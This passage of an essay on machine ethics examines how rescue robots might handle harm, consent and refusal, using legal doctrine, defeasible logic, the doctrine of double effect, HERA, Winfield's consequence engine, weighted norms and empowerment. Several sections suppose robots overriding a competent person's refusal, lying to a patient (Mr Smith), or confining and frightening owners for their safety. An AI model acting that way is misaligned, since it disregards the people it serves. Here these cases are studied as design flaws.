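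The answer then depends on whether the person is competent. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults can do this, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise. A robot might test understanding by asking what will happen if the person stays. Someone who answers that the fire is out has not understood, but someone who says he will probably die and still won't leave while his wife is upstairs apparently has. He may agree to leave if the robot looks for her.

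Capacity is difficult to judge even in a hospital. LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes a drunk crash victim, with a blood alcohol level of 0.233 per cent, who tried to leave when doctors proposed an invasive test for internal bleeding. They restrained and sedated him, and he sued. Rhode Island's supreme court ruled that the hospital could rely on the emergency exception as a defence. When there is more time, a judge can decide. UK Human Rights Blog's *Judge orders that patient be operated on against her will* (2010) reports that an English judge ordered sedation and life-saving surgery for a woman with learning disabilities. A robot in a fire cannot consult a judge or run a blood test, and carbon monoxide, as well as drink, pain or fear, may have confused the person it is trying to rescue.

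The robot may drag out a competent person who meant their refusal, or leave behind a confused person who did not. Both mistakes are serious, but only the second is irreversible. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal held that doubt about a refusal should be resolved in favour of preserving life. That seems right for a robot too, provided the doubt comes from something specific, such as slurred speech or a wrong answer. If refusing rescue were enough to prove confusion, nobody could ever refuse. The Massachusetts court allowed doctors and juries to consider the refusal as evidence about competence, but not to treat it as decisive.

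A refusal still applies after the person loses consciousness, because Lord Goff's limit covers wishes the helper already knows. A robot that waited for the person to pass out and then dragged them away would be evading the rule. But if someone collapses a minute after refusing, the smoke may already have been affecting their judgement when they spoke, which is a specific reason to doubt the refusal.

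### Writing the exception as rules

Programmers can represent a rule with exceptions in defeasible logic, which the logician Donald Nute developed in the 1980s. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger rule supports the opposite. Five such rules cover most of what the courts require:

- Ban: if an action would hurt or injure a person, the robot must not do it.
- Emergency: if a person faces imminent death or grave injury, the action would probably prevent it with less expected harm, and nothing gentler would work in time, the robot may do it.
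- Refusal: if the person understands the danger and refuses the action, the robot must not do it.
- Rescue: if the robot may do something that would save a person from imminent death or grave injury, it must do it.
- Care: whenever the robot hurts or injures a person, it must use the gentlest method that works, get medical help and report what it did.

The designer then ranks Emergency above Ban, and Refusal above Emergency. To reach a conclusion, the program finds the rules whose conditions are met and discards any that a higher-ranking rule contradicts.

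In the fire case, the program reasons as follows:

1. Dragging the person would hurt, so Ban supports "must not drag".
2. The fire will probably kill them, dragging would save them at the cost of some pain, and there is no time for a gentler method. Emergency therefore supports "may drag".
3. Emergency ranks above Ban, and nobody has refused, so the robot may drag them.
4. Rescue turns this permission into a duty.
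5. Care makes the robot pull from the shoulders, support the head, call an ambulance and report the rescue.

Step 4 is necessary because permission alone does not make a robot act. The altered robots in "Little Lost Robot" could have had the Emergency rule and still stood by.

In the refusal case, the first two steps are the same. But the person understands the danger and has refused, so Refusal supports "must not drag" and defeats Emergency. Rescue no longer applies to the drag, because it covers only what the robot may do. It still applies to any useful action the person has not refused, such as closing the door against the smoke or putting out the fire. If the robot then learns that the person believes the fire is out, the conditions for Refusal are no longer met, and the program concludes that the robot must drag them. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, a new fact can't cancel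 a conclusion that already follows.

| Case | Does Emergency apply? | Does Refusal apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Yes | No | Drag |
| Spine | Yes, because the fire is the greater danger | No | Drag, protecting the neck |
| Roadside | No, because waiting is safer | No | Wait with the person |
| Trapped limb | Only if nothing gentler will free them in time | No | Break or cut as a last resort |
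| Refusal | Yes | Yes | Don't drag, but help in other ways |

Because the rules are ranked, Refusal is a veto whenever it applies, however large the benefit. The rules still involve some calculation, because Emergency requires comparing expected harms. They also allow the trapped-limb rescue without addressing whether it matters that the injury is the means of escape, which is the concern of the doctrine of double effect.

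The designer must also decide what the program assumes when it lacks evidence, and these assumptions may decide more cases than the ranking does. Like the courts, the program should require positive evidence of danger before it uses Emergency, and should presume that an adult who has heard the warning and answers sensibly is competent.

Care also raises a logical problem, which the philosopher James Forrester described in 1984. Suppose the law forbids murder, but requires anyone who does commit murder to do it gently. A man who is going to commit murder must therefore do it gently. Since murdering gently is a way of murdering, the standard logic of obligation implies that he must murder. A program that reasoned this way could turn a duty to hurt people gently into a duty to hurt them. The designer can avoid this by using Care only to choose among ways of doing something the robot is already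 going to do. Care should also apply to unjustified breaches, so a robot that mistakes steam for smoke and drags someone out must still call for help.

### Missing and conflicting exceptions

If the designer lists the emergencies that justify a breach, such as fire, flood and gas leaks, the robot will leave someone under a collapsing ceiling because that danger isn't on the list. A general phrase like "imminent death or grave injury" covers the ceiling, but then the robot has to recognise the danger by itself. General words also leave room for dispute. Seven judges in California split four to three over whether "emergency care" covered pulling a woman out of a car.

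Some emergencies fall outside even the general wording. Limmer and O'Keefe's textbook allows ambulance crews to move a patient who blocks the way to others. Suppose a man with a broken hip is lying in a doorway, safe from a fire himself but blocking the escape of three people. The Emergency rule does not permit the robot to move him, because he is not in danger. A designer could add an exception for saving other people, but it would let the robot hurt one person for the benefit of others, which is much harder to justify than hurting someone for their own benefit.

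Each new exception may also conflict with the existing ones. Lord Goff's limit on officious helpers could become a rule that the robot must leave a rescue to a better-placed helper who is available and willing. Suppose that firefighters are two minutes away and the room may reach flashover within one minute. The Emergency exception supports dragging the person out, but the new rule supports waiting. Without a ranking between them, a cautious program draws neither conclusion. If the new rule ranks higher, the robot leaves the person in the fire. If Emergency ranks higher, the robot may start amputating a trapped limb even when a surgeon has just arrived. It would be better to change the new rule's condition so that the robot gives way only to a helper who can act in time.

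Lawyers often settle such conflicts by preferring the more specific rule. This works when one rule covers only some of the situations the other covers, but many exceptions overlap only partly. Suppose a father in the fire is clutching his young daughter and refuses to let the robot touch either of them. The robot may have to respect his refusal for himself, but his daughter is in danger too, and the robot can't free her without forcing his arms apart. Neither the exception for refusals nor an exception for rescuing other people is more specific.

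The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of exceptions. Ten exceptions form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Many pairs will never conflict, but someone has to check them, and some conflicts will appear only in a real building. The designer therefore needs a fallback for cases the rules don't settle. Standing still would leave the person in the fire, so a rescue robot might ask a remote operator. If nobody replies within a few seconds, it might take the option with the least expected harm.

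## Testing whether the harm is a means or a side effect

The ranked rules let a robot drag someone out of a fire and, as a last resort, cut off a trapped limb, because the fire threatens worse harm in both cases. The pain of being dragged is a side effect of the rescue, but cutting off the limb is the means of freeing the person. Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good act even when it would not be permissible as the means or the aim.

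### The conditions

The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, one of two in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, sets four conditions for an act with a good and a bad effect:

- The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
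- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect does not produce the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The fire case meets all four conditions. Pulling someone across a floor is not wrong in itself. The robot aims to get the person out, and it foresees the pain but does not intend it. The pain does not help the rescue, because the robot could still pull the person to the street if they felt nothing. Saving a life is a good enough reason to cause a minute of pain.

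Dragging someone roughly to safety could also meet the four conditions, so many philosophers add a requirement to minimise the harm. A robot needs that requirement too, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid breaking the person's leg.

The spine case is less clear. Damage to the spinal cord would not help the rescue, which suggests that it is a side effect. Defenders of the doctrine likewise say that if a parent throws a child out of a burning building to save its life, the child's death would be a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is incomplete, because the parent does not intend the child's death but does choose to expose the child to a risk of death as a means of escaping a greater one. The robot likewise chooses a drag that risks spinal damage. The result may therefore depend on whether the test is applied to the damage or to the risk of damage.

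### How HERA applies the test

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that checks actions against several ethical principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe the library and a robot, IMMANUEL, that uses it to explain moral judgements. A programmer has to supply the available actions, their consequences, the causal links between them, a value for each action and consequence, and a list of what the agent intends. For the fire case, with invented values, the input might be:

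- Actions: drag or leave.
- Causal links: dragging causes pain and gets the person outside, and being outside lets them survive.
- Values: −1 for pain, +10 for survival, −10 for death and 0 for everything else.
- Intention of dragging: survival.

HERA tests whether the pain is a means by setting "pain" to false, overriding the link that produces it, and recomputing the other consequences. The person still gets outside and survives, so the pain did not cause the survival. HERA also checks that the action has no negative value in itself, that the robot intends something good and nothing bad, and that the total value of the action's consequences is above zero. Here the total is 9, so HERA returns "permissible". When an action fails, HERA reports which conditions it violated.

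In the roadside case, the person survives with or without the drag because an ambulance is coming. HERA therefore doesn't count the survival as a consequence of the drag. Only the pain counts, so the total is −1 and HERA forbids the drag. A later version of the software, Juno, might allow it. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives conditions for Juno under which the program adds up every consequence that holds, whether or not the action caused it. The drag would then score 9 and pass.

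Consequences in HERA are either true or false, so a programmer can't enter a one-in-four chance of paralysis. If the programmer treats paralysis as certain and gives it a value of −6, dragging the person in the spine case still passes, with a total of 3. The rescue in the refusal case passes too, because none of the conditions concerns what the person wants. The programmer could give a negative value to moving people against their will, but HERA would treat this as one more side effect for the rescue to outweigh.

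HERA also mishandles harms that would have happened anyway. In one of its test cases, a crew throws the heaviest person off a sinking boat to save the other three. He would have drowned with the boat, so under HERA's test, throwing him overboard does not cause his death and is permitted. The counterfactual account of harm has the same flaw, since it implies that the careless rescuer does no harm by breaking the neck of someone the fire would have killed.

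### The strict "do no harm" principle

HERA includes a much stricter principle, "do no harm", which forbids any action that has negative consequences, according to the slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* session. Doing nothing is always permitted, because it causes nothing. In the fire case, the principle forbids the robot from dragging the person to safety but allows it to do nothing while they burn. In effect, this is the bare ban on causing pain that Calo objected to. The slides also describe a robot that steps in front of people to turn them away from danger, causing them slight discomfort. If discomfort has a negative value, the principle forbids this too.

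In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) adapted these principles to plans with several steps. Their version of "do no harm" counts only harm that remains when the plan ends, so it would permit dragging a person if the pain had stopped by then, but would still forbid it if the person were left paralysed.

The paper also defines an "Asimovian principle", which rules out any plan that ends in a harm some other plan would have avoided. No plan satisfies it in the trapped-limb case, because cutting takes a limb the person would have kept if left alone, and leaving them alone ends in a death that cutting would have prevented. This is the deadlock between Asimov's two clauses, and the paper reports the same result for two standard dilemmas about a runaway tram.

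### The trapped limb

Suppose that a fallen beam has pinned a person's arm, and the robot can free them only by breaking the arm. In HERA's terms, breaking the arm causes a broken arm, which frees the person, who then gets outside and survives. The robot still intends the person's survival. If the broken arm has a value of −4, the total is 6, so the good clearly outweighs the harm.

HERA now sets "broken arm" to false. With that change, the person stays pinned and dies, so the broken arm is a cause of the survival. HERA forbids the rescue because a bad consequence has produced a good one. Lord Goff thought the amputation after a railway accident could be lawful, but HERA would forbid it too.

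HERA's developers tested it on a milder case with the same structure. A care robot falsely tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief is worth −1 and his health +5, but HERA forbids the lie because the belief is the means to his health. Like the person under the beam, Mr Smith both suffers the harm and gets the benefit.

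Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use another test in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Their theorem prover derives conclusions from statements about the situation, including what the agent believes, intends and ought to do. To determine whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still comes about.

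One test case was a runaway trolley heading for two people. Diverting the trolley onto a side track kills a third person there, but the two would be saved even if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect. Pushing the third person in front of the trolley makes the harm a means, because nothing else would stop the trolley. The program permitted the diversion and rejected the push.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is less intuitive when the harm and the good effect involve the same objects. This is always true of a rescue, because the person who feels the pain is the person the robot saves. If the program deletes every statement about that person, it also deletes the statement that the person gets outside. The program would therefore probably classify the pain of an ordinary drag as a means, and forbid the rescue even in the fire case.

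The proposed test for planning software works better here. It counts an effect as a means if one step of the plan requires it and a later step produces the good effect. No step of the fire rescue requires the person to be in pain, so that rescue passes. The trapped-limb rescue still fails, because pulling the person clear of the beam requires the arm to be broken.

### Harm for the same person's good

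One reply is that the doctrine restricts harming one person for the sake of another, and was never about surgery. Many standard examples fit this description, such as bombing civilians to break an enemy's resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says it is a misreading to think that causing harm as a means is always wrong in itself, since surgeons amputate limbs to save lives while regretting the damage. Moral theologians have another principle for such cases. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Two Principles of Moral Theology* lists a "Principle of Totality", which concerns destroying an organ or altering its function, separately from double effect.

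But defenders of the doctrine have long applied it to single patients. For example, they say a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain while foreseeing that it will hasten death, but may not give the same dose in order to kill. (Palliative care specialists say properly used morphine rarely has this effect.) If the distinction between means and side effects applies to this patient, its defenders have to explain why it doesn't apply to an amputation. They could say it covers only the gravest harms, such as death, but a designer would then have to decide whether losing an arm is grave enough.

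The reply also permits too much. If the rule doesn't cover harm done to someone for their own good, the robot may lie to Mr Smith, and presumably may also frighten or hurt him if that gets him to exercise.

Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, avoids an exemption by arguing that a surgeon foresees the loss of the limb without intending it. He relies on Aquinas, who thought that a decayed limb may be cut off because it endangers the rest of the body. But Aquinas also held that cutting off a healthy limb always injures the whole. The arm under the beam may be healthy, and it endangers the person only because it is stuck. Aquinas's argument about diseased limbs could be extended to trapped ones, but he doesn't extend it himself.

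A more promising repair is to record who suffers the harm and who gets the benefit. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their models left this out. Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added a principle based on Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means. If an act uses a person as a means, that person must also be one of its goals. Breaking the arm of the owner trapped under the beam satisfies this principle, because the robot does it to save the owner, while pushing someone in front of a trolley to save others violates it. But as worded, the principle would seem to permit the lie to Mr Smith and the forced rescue of someone who refuses. A designer would still have to limit it to emergencies and let a competent person's refusal override it.

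### Where the harm ends and the means begins

HERA's verdict also depends on how the programmer divides up events. Dennis and Fisher discovered this with a program for a smart home that could switch on the lights and start an evacuation. They gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. When they simulated a fire at night, the program did not start an evacuation. People needed light to find their way out, so something slightly bad was the means to something very good, and the program ruled this out regardless of the size of the benefit.

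The developers could not agree on a remedy. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and using electricity would no longer be one of the steps that lead to safety.

The same edit makes HERA permit the rescue of the person under the beam. The programmer makes "arm broken" neutral and adds "arm disabled", worth −4, as a further consequence. If HERA sets the disability to false, the person still gets free, so the disability is a side effect. But the edit would also make HERA permit pushing someone in front of a trolley, unless the programmer has marked pushing as wrong in itself, because a body on the track stops the trolley and death is a further consequence. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have no agreed way of telling when a harm is so close to the means that the agent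 must intend it.

People's intuitions about what is intended may not reliably show whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A programmer who already approves of emergency amputations may therefore list the lost limb as a side effect, and HERA's verdict will then reflect that approval.

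Other experiments give the doctrine some support. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues, in which many people judged trolley problems in line with double effect, whatever their moral outlook. However, these problems typically involve harming one person to save others, so they do not show what people think of breaking someone's arm to save that same person's life. People may also hold a robot to a different standard, since Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human.

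### What a robot intends

In HERA, a robot's intentions are whatever the programmer lists. The 2019 paper on plans instead treats the planning software's goal as the robot's intention. This is less arbitrary, because the goal determines what the robot does.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject inferring a robot's intentions from the values it assigns to outcomes. Most people value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to win it, because they know they almost certainly won't. In another example, two self-driving cars must each hit either a dog or a human. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with double effect, although the two behave identically in this emergency. An inspector therefore needs access to a system's intentions. If the system is a black box that turns sensor readings into movements,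 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think nobody can verify that it complies. The system could state its intentions in words, but the inspector would have to trust the statement.

The designer's purpose is easier to establish than the goal in a robot's plan, but it is too general. A manufacturer may build every robot to save lives and still produce one that has learned to do something else. An inspector can also test which goal the plan contains. If the beam trapping a person's arm shifts and the arm comes free, a robot whose goal is to get the person out will stop cutting, while one whose goal includes the amputation will continue.

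Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, doubt that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. They think a bad intention shows a fault in the agent's reasoning but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. This is persuasive in the fire case. Even if a robot drags people out only to collect data on its grip, the person on the floor still needs to be dragged out. The robot's makers should correct its goal, because it may hurt someone when there is no fire, but they shouldn't interrupt a rescue to do it.

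## Predicting consequences before acting

HERA and the formula for expected harm both rely on someone to supply the consequences of dragging a person out of a fire. A robot inside the building has to work them out for itself. It must list possible actions, simulate each one, score the results and choose. An error at any step can lead to a bad choice. If pulling the person by the shoulders isn't on the list, the robot can't choose it, and if the simulation leaves out smoke, waiting looks harmless.

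Researchers have worked on programs that predict the consequences of a robot's actions before it acts since the 1990s, often with Asimov's First Law as the rule. Their systems ran on computers or small laboratory robots, and none of them had to lift or drag a person.

### Constraints on what a planner may disturb

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked four questions:

- How should a designer define harm formally?
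- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computing?
- What should it do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm?
- When should it stop a human from harming herself?

Weld and Etzioni were thinking partly of "softbots", programs that carry out errands on a computer. A softbot told to free up disk space might delete irreplaceable files. Scoring every outcome could prevent this, but in the worst case the program would have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Weld and Etzioni instead gave the planner constraints and let it accept any plan that satisfied them.

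Their main constraint, *dont-disturb*, forbids any action in the plan from making a condition false if it was true at the start. For example, the condition might be that every file either has a copy on backup tape or still exists. Only new violations count, so the planner doesn't have to repair conditions that were already false.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks its effects against each constraint. If an effect might violate one, the planner has four options, which would work like this in a rescue:

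- Disavow: the effect was already true, so the action changes nothing. If the constraint concerns pain and the person is already in pain, the planner may drag them.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner prevents. If dragging worsens the fracture only when the robot pulls on the legs, the planner commits to pulling from the shoulders.
- Evade: the constraint allows an alternative, and the planner makes it true. A softbot copies the file to tape before deleting it. A designer could likewise require that a person be "unhurt or rescued from a fire".
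- Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Disavowal permits too much here. "In pain" is either true or false, so once someone is in pain, the constraint no longer protects them from worse pain. Evasion works better, provided that the model treats dragging someone out as a single action that ends outside the building. But the designer has to word the alternative carefully, because "unhurt or not in a fire" would let the robot hurt anyone who isn't in a fire.

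A weaker constraint, *restore*, has to hold only when the plan ends, and the robot's goal takes priority over it. A designer could put pain under *restore* and lasting damage under *dont-disturb*. A robot ordered to free a trapped person could hurt them during the rescue, and would look for something to relieve the pain afterwards. It would still refuse to cut off a trapped limb, because nothing overrides *dont-disturb*.

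The planner wouldn't begin a rescue without an order. Weld and Etzioni assumed that their agent was the only cause of change, so in its model the fire never spreads and a person left on the floor stays as they are. They considered extending the constraints to cover harm that people do to themselves, but guessed that users would find this extremely annoying. They also feared that the agent might neglect useful work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent. Their planner therefore covers the injury clause and leaves the inaction clause open.

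### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and his colleagues built a robot that predicts both its own actions and those of people. Its "consequence engine" simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. According to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), the engine chooses an action that is safe by default if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human.

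*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) illustrates the rule with scores of 0 for someone who is safe, 4 for someone in a collision and 10 for someone who falls into a hole. The robot may therefore bump into a person to stop them falling.

Suppose a painful drag scores 4 and burning to death scores 10. In the fire case, the robot drags the person out. It would also cut off a trapped limb if the designer scored that loss below 10. In the roadside case, waiting scores 0, so the robot waits. The rule does not take into account what the person says, so in the refusal case the robot drags them out anyway.

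In the experiments, the rescuer was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. A second e-puck acted as a proxy human and headed straight for a virtual hole it couldn't detect. The experimenters told the rescuer where the hole was. The rescuer moved into the proxy's path and set off its collision avoidance, which turned the proxy away from the hole in every run.

Winfield's team then added a second proxy human. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was always time to save one. Videos showed that it sometimes started towards one proxy, detected the other and switched to it, and so reached neither in time. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write one. Sticking to the first choice, as the robots in Asimov's later novel do, would prevent this switching even if that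 choice were arbitrary.

A later version used two humanoid Nao robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the e-puck divided its space into discrete positions and evaluated every possible move, whereas the Nao sampled only some of its options. *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017) describes an arena measuring 3 metres by 2.5, where the robot guessed the proxy's destination from the direction it faced, then compared going to either of two destinations with intercepting the proxy at one of three points. The design also lets the robot generate more options if it rules out all the first ones. That would help in a rescue, where the first few grips it considers may all be bad.

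None of these robots had to hurt anyone. The proxy humans swerved before contact, so the engine never had to predict the effect of gripping a broken leg.

### A First Law agent on a grid

Alvarez and colleagues, most of them master's students at the University of Bergen, wrote a simulation in which a robot guards a human walking across a 15-by-15 grid of tiles, some of them lava. They had to define each phrase of the First Law in terms a program could check. The robot injures the human if it moves into the human's tile. It allows harm if it lets the human step onto lava, and inaction means making no attempt to stop this.

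Under the first definition, any contact is an injury, so the robot can rescue people only by standing in their way. It can block someone from entering a burning building but cannot drag out a person who is already inside.

The robot doesn't know where the human is going. It sees only which way the human is facing and how far away the lava is. In the main scenario, the human is in low danger six tiles from the lava and in high danger at four or fewer. When the human's goal was a safe tile near the lava, the robot still tried to block the way. A shorter warning distance would prevent some of this interference, but the robot would sometimes react too late.

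Alvarez and colleagues point out that blocking someone who is in no danger doesn't violate any of Asimov's laws, because the laws don't count a loss of freedom as harm. A cleverer robot could obey the laws by keeping its owners at home, or by frightening them into staying there. Adding the Second Law wouldn't help when someone refuses rescue, because their agent would ignore an order to stop, just as the robot on Mercury ignored Powell's order to stay away.

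They also ask whether a robot that tries to save someone and fails has broken the law. It hasn't in their program, which defines inaction as not trying. A designer who used that definition would have to specify how hard the robot must try, or a token effort such as tugging at the person's sleeve would be enough.

### What a proof can establish

Tests cover only the situations someone thinks to set up. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the consequence engine so they could use a model checker, software that explores every possible run of a program. They modelled a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre, a robot and two humans. At each step, each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

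They proved that the robot always reached its own target, but couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a human. For each human, they proved that if the robot believed the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to the human, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of about 72 per cent, because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner of the grid.

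Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, the robot falls in the hole, or the robot is in a collision. In all 65,536 resulting cases, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action would too.

A similar proof for a rescue robot could show that it never leaves someone to burn when it predicts that dragging them out would save them. This would be useful because it would rule out a whole class of programming mistakes, but it would not show that the predictions are accurate or that the scores are right. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine depends on its simulator and on priorities that someone else has set, and that it scores an outcome as equally bad in every context.

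The engine simulates only one action at a time, which could be fatal in a fire. To drag a person out, the robot must first take hold of them, which hurts and doesn't yet save them. If the simulation stops there, taking hold scores 4, while waiting scores 0 because the fire hasn't reached the person. The robot therefore waits, then repeats the comparison a moment later and waits again. To avoid this, it has to simulate the whole rescue.

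More recently, researchers have tried to check the priorities as well as the program. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, a mathematical notation for how events change the state of a system, to represent ethical decisions based on risk. Verification checks whether a program follows its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right. For validation, the paper cites an earlier proposal for an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. For a rescue robot, experienced fire and ambulance crews might be better judges than ethicists, at least in the spine and roadside cases.

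### Weighted norms

The consequence engine ignores how likely each outcome is. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, include probabilities. They simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms and gave each a weight:

- Keep all rooms clean: 1.
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking: 5.
- Don't get damaged: 200.
- Don't injure humans or allow them to be injured: 40,000.

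The robot may suspend a norm for one time step, but this incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties are multiplied by 0.99 for each time step of delay. The program looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total penalty.

In one scenario, broken glass lies in the robot's room. At each step, the person next door has a 12.5 per cent chance of walking in and getting hurt. Ignoring the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125, or 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

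In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and has an 80 per cent chance of still talking when the robot arrives. The expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. The penalty for leaving the glass on the floor for ever is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

The injury norm combines Asimov's two clauses under a single weight, so a cut foot counts as much as a death. In the fire case, this gives the wrong answer if pain counts as injury. Suppose, as before, that a person left in the building dies with probability 0.9, and that each injury counts once. Dragging them out is certain to hurt them, so the expected penalty is 40,000. The expected penalty for leaving them is 0.9 × 40,000, or 36,000. The robot therefore leaves them in the building, because death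 is slightly less certain than pain.

A designer can fix this by separating the norms. Suppose "do not hurt" has a weight of 200 and "do not let anyone die" has a weight of 40,000. If the pain counts once, dragging the person carries a penalty of 200 and leaving them carries a penalty of 36,000. The robot would refuse the rescue only if the designer gave pain at least nine-tenths the weight of death. In the roadside case, leaving the person carries no penalty, so the robot doesn't move them.

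Discounting later harm causes a different problem. Suppose dragging the person away takes 60 steps and hurts throughout, and the fire will reach the person after 100 steps.

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person | 13,177 |
| Starts dragging at once | 9,057 |
| Waits 40 steps, then drags | 6,059 |

The robot puts off the rescue until the last possible moment because later pain counts for less. Adding smoke to the model would shorten the delay, since each step of waiting would then increase the risk of death. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of later violations is debatable. They mention the alternative of minimising the average wrongness per step over an endless future. But temporary violations don't affect that average, so the robot would have no reason to keep the pain short.

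The method assumes the robot knows the probability of every result, which it wouldn't in a real fire. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms are manageable, but a robot that also had norms about refusals, bystanders and medical care might not finish computing before the room reached flashover.

### Keeping a person's options open

A list of norms is only as good as the words in it, and a robot may not understand "harm" or "injure" as people do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose a measure that needs no such words. Empowerment is the amount of influence that someone's actions could have on what they later perceive. For a single step, the formula is

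empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the person's action, S is what they sense afterwards, and I is the information that S carries about A, in bits. "Max" means the highest value over all the ways the person might choose among their actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone who can reach eight places has 3 bits, and someone who can't move has none. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two people in separate locked rooms. The one with a key has more empowerment, even if she never uses it.

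Salge and Polani suggest that a robot could protect people by choosing actions that keep their empowerment high. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't harm the robot. The person has the most empowerment when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot would prefer to move there, although nobody gave it the goal of blocking lasers.

*Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a Scientific American essay from the same research group, applies the idea to a case much like Calo's. A robot would generally avoid pushing people, but would push someone out of the way of a falling object. The push might still hurt them, though less than the object would. Restraining someone reduces their empowerment for a short time, while a serious injury could remove it altogether.

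In the fire case, whether the robot drags the person out depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the person on the floor can crawl to any of four places, which gives them 2 bits. While the robot is dragging them, they can't go anywhere by themselves, so they have 0 bits. Once outside, they can reach sixteen places with a helper's arm to lean on, which gives them 4 bits. If they die, they have 0. A robot that looks only a few seconds ahead compares 2 bits for leaving the person with 0 for dragging them, so it leaves them alone. If it looks past the moment when the fire arrives, it compares 0 bits for leaving them with 4 for dragging them, so it drags them out.

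Salge and Polani call this time horizon a critical limitation, because the measure works best for immediate effects. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. Researchers have found shortcuts, such as sampling some of the sequences, but a one-minute rescue is still long to simulate.

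Empowerment avoids Calo's problem because it doesn't count pain, except when pain limits what the person can do. For the same reason, it gives the robot little incentive to be gentle if rough handling does no lasting damage. It would also permit some forms of torture, just as defining injury as bodily damage does.

The trapped-limb case is more troubling. A pinned person has almost no options, even without a fire, and cutting off the limb would restore many. If a crew with lifting equipment is an hour away and the robot can't predict that far ahead, it might amputate unnecessarily.

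In the refusal case, empowerment favours dragging the person out, since someone who dies has no options left. Salge and Polani's second measure gives the refusal some weight. It tracks the person's influence over the robot, which is greater if the robot reliably stops when told to. But they conjecture that this measure is only a short-term substitute for the person's own empowerment over a long enough period. If so, a robot that looks far enough ahead will override the refusal. The essay argues that empowerment would at least stop robots from confining people for their own protection, because confinement removes options. That is an advantage over Alvarez and colleagues' agent, but it doesn't help someone who chooses to stay in a burning building.

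Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the original measure has no clear connection with people's ability to achieve goals. Their replacement starts with a wide range of goals that a person might have. For each goal, the robot estimates C, the probability that the person will attain it, reduced if it would take a long time. It then calculates

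power = log₂ ΣC²

where Σ means the sum over all the goals. Squaring C favours reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The estimates come from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, whereas the original measure assumes that they could use every option perfectly.

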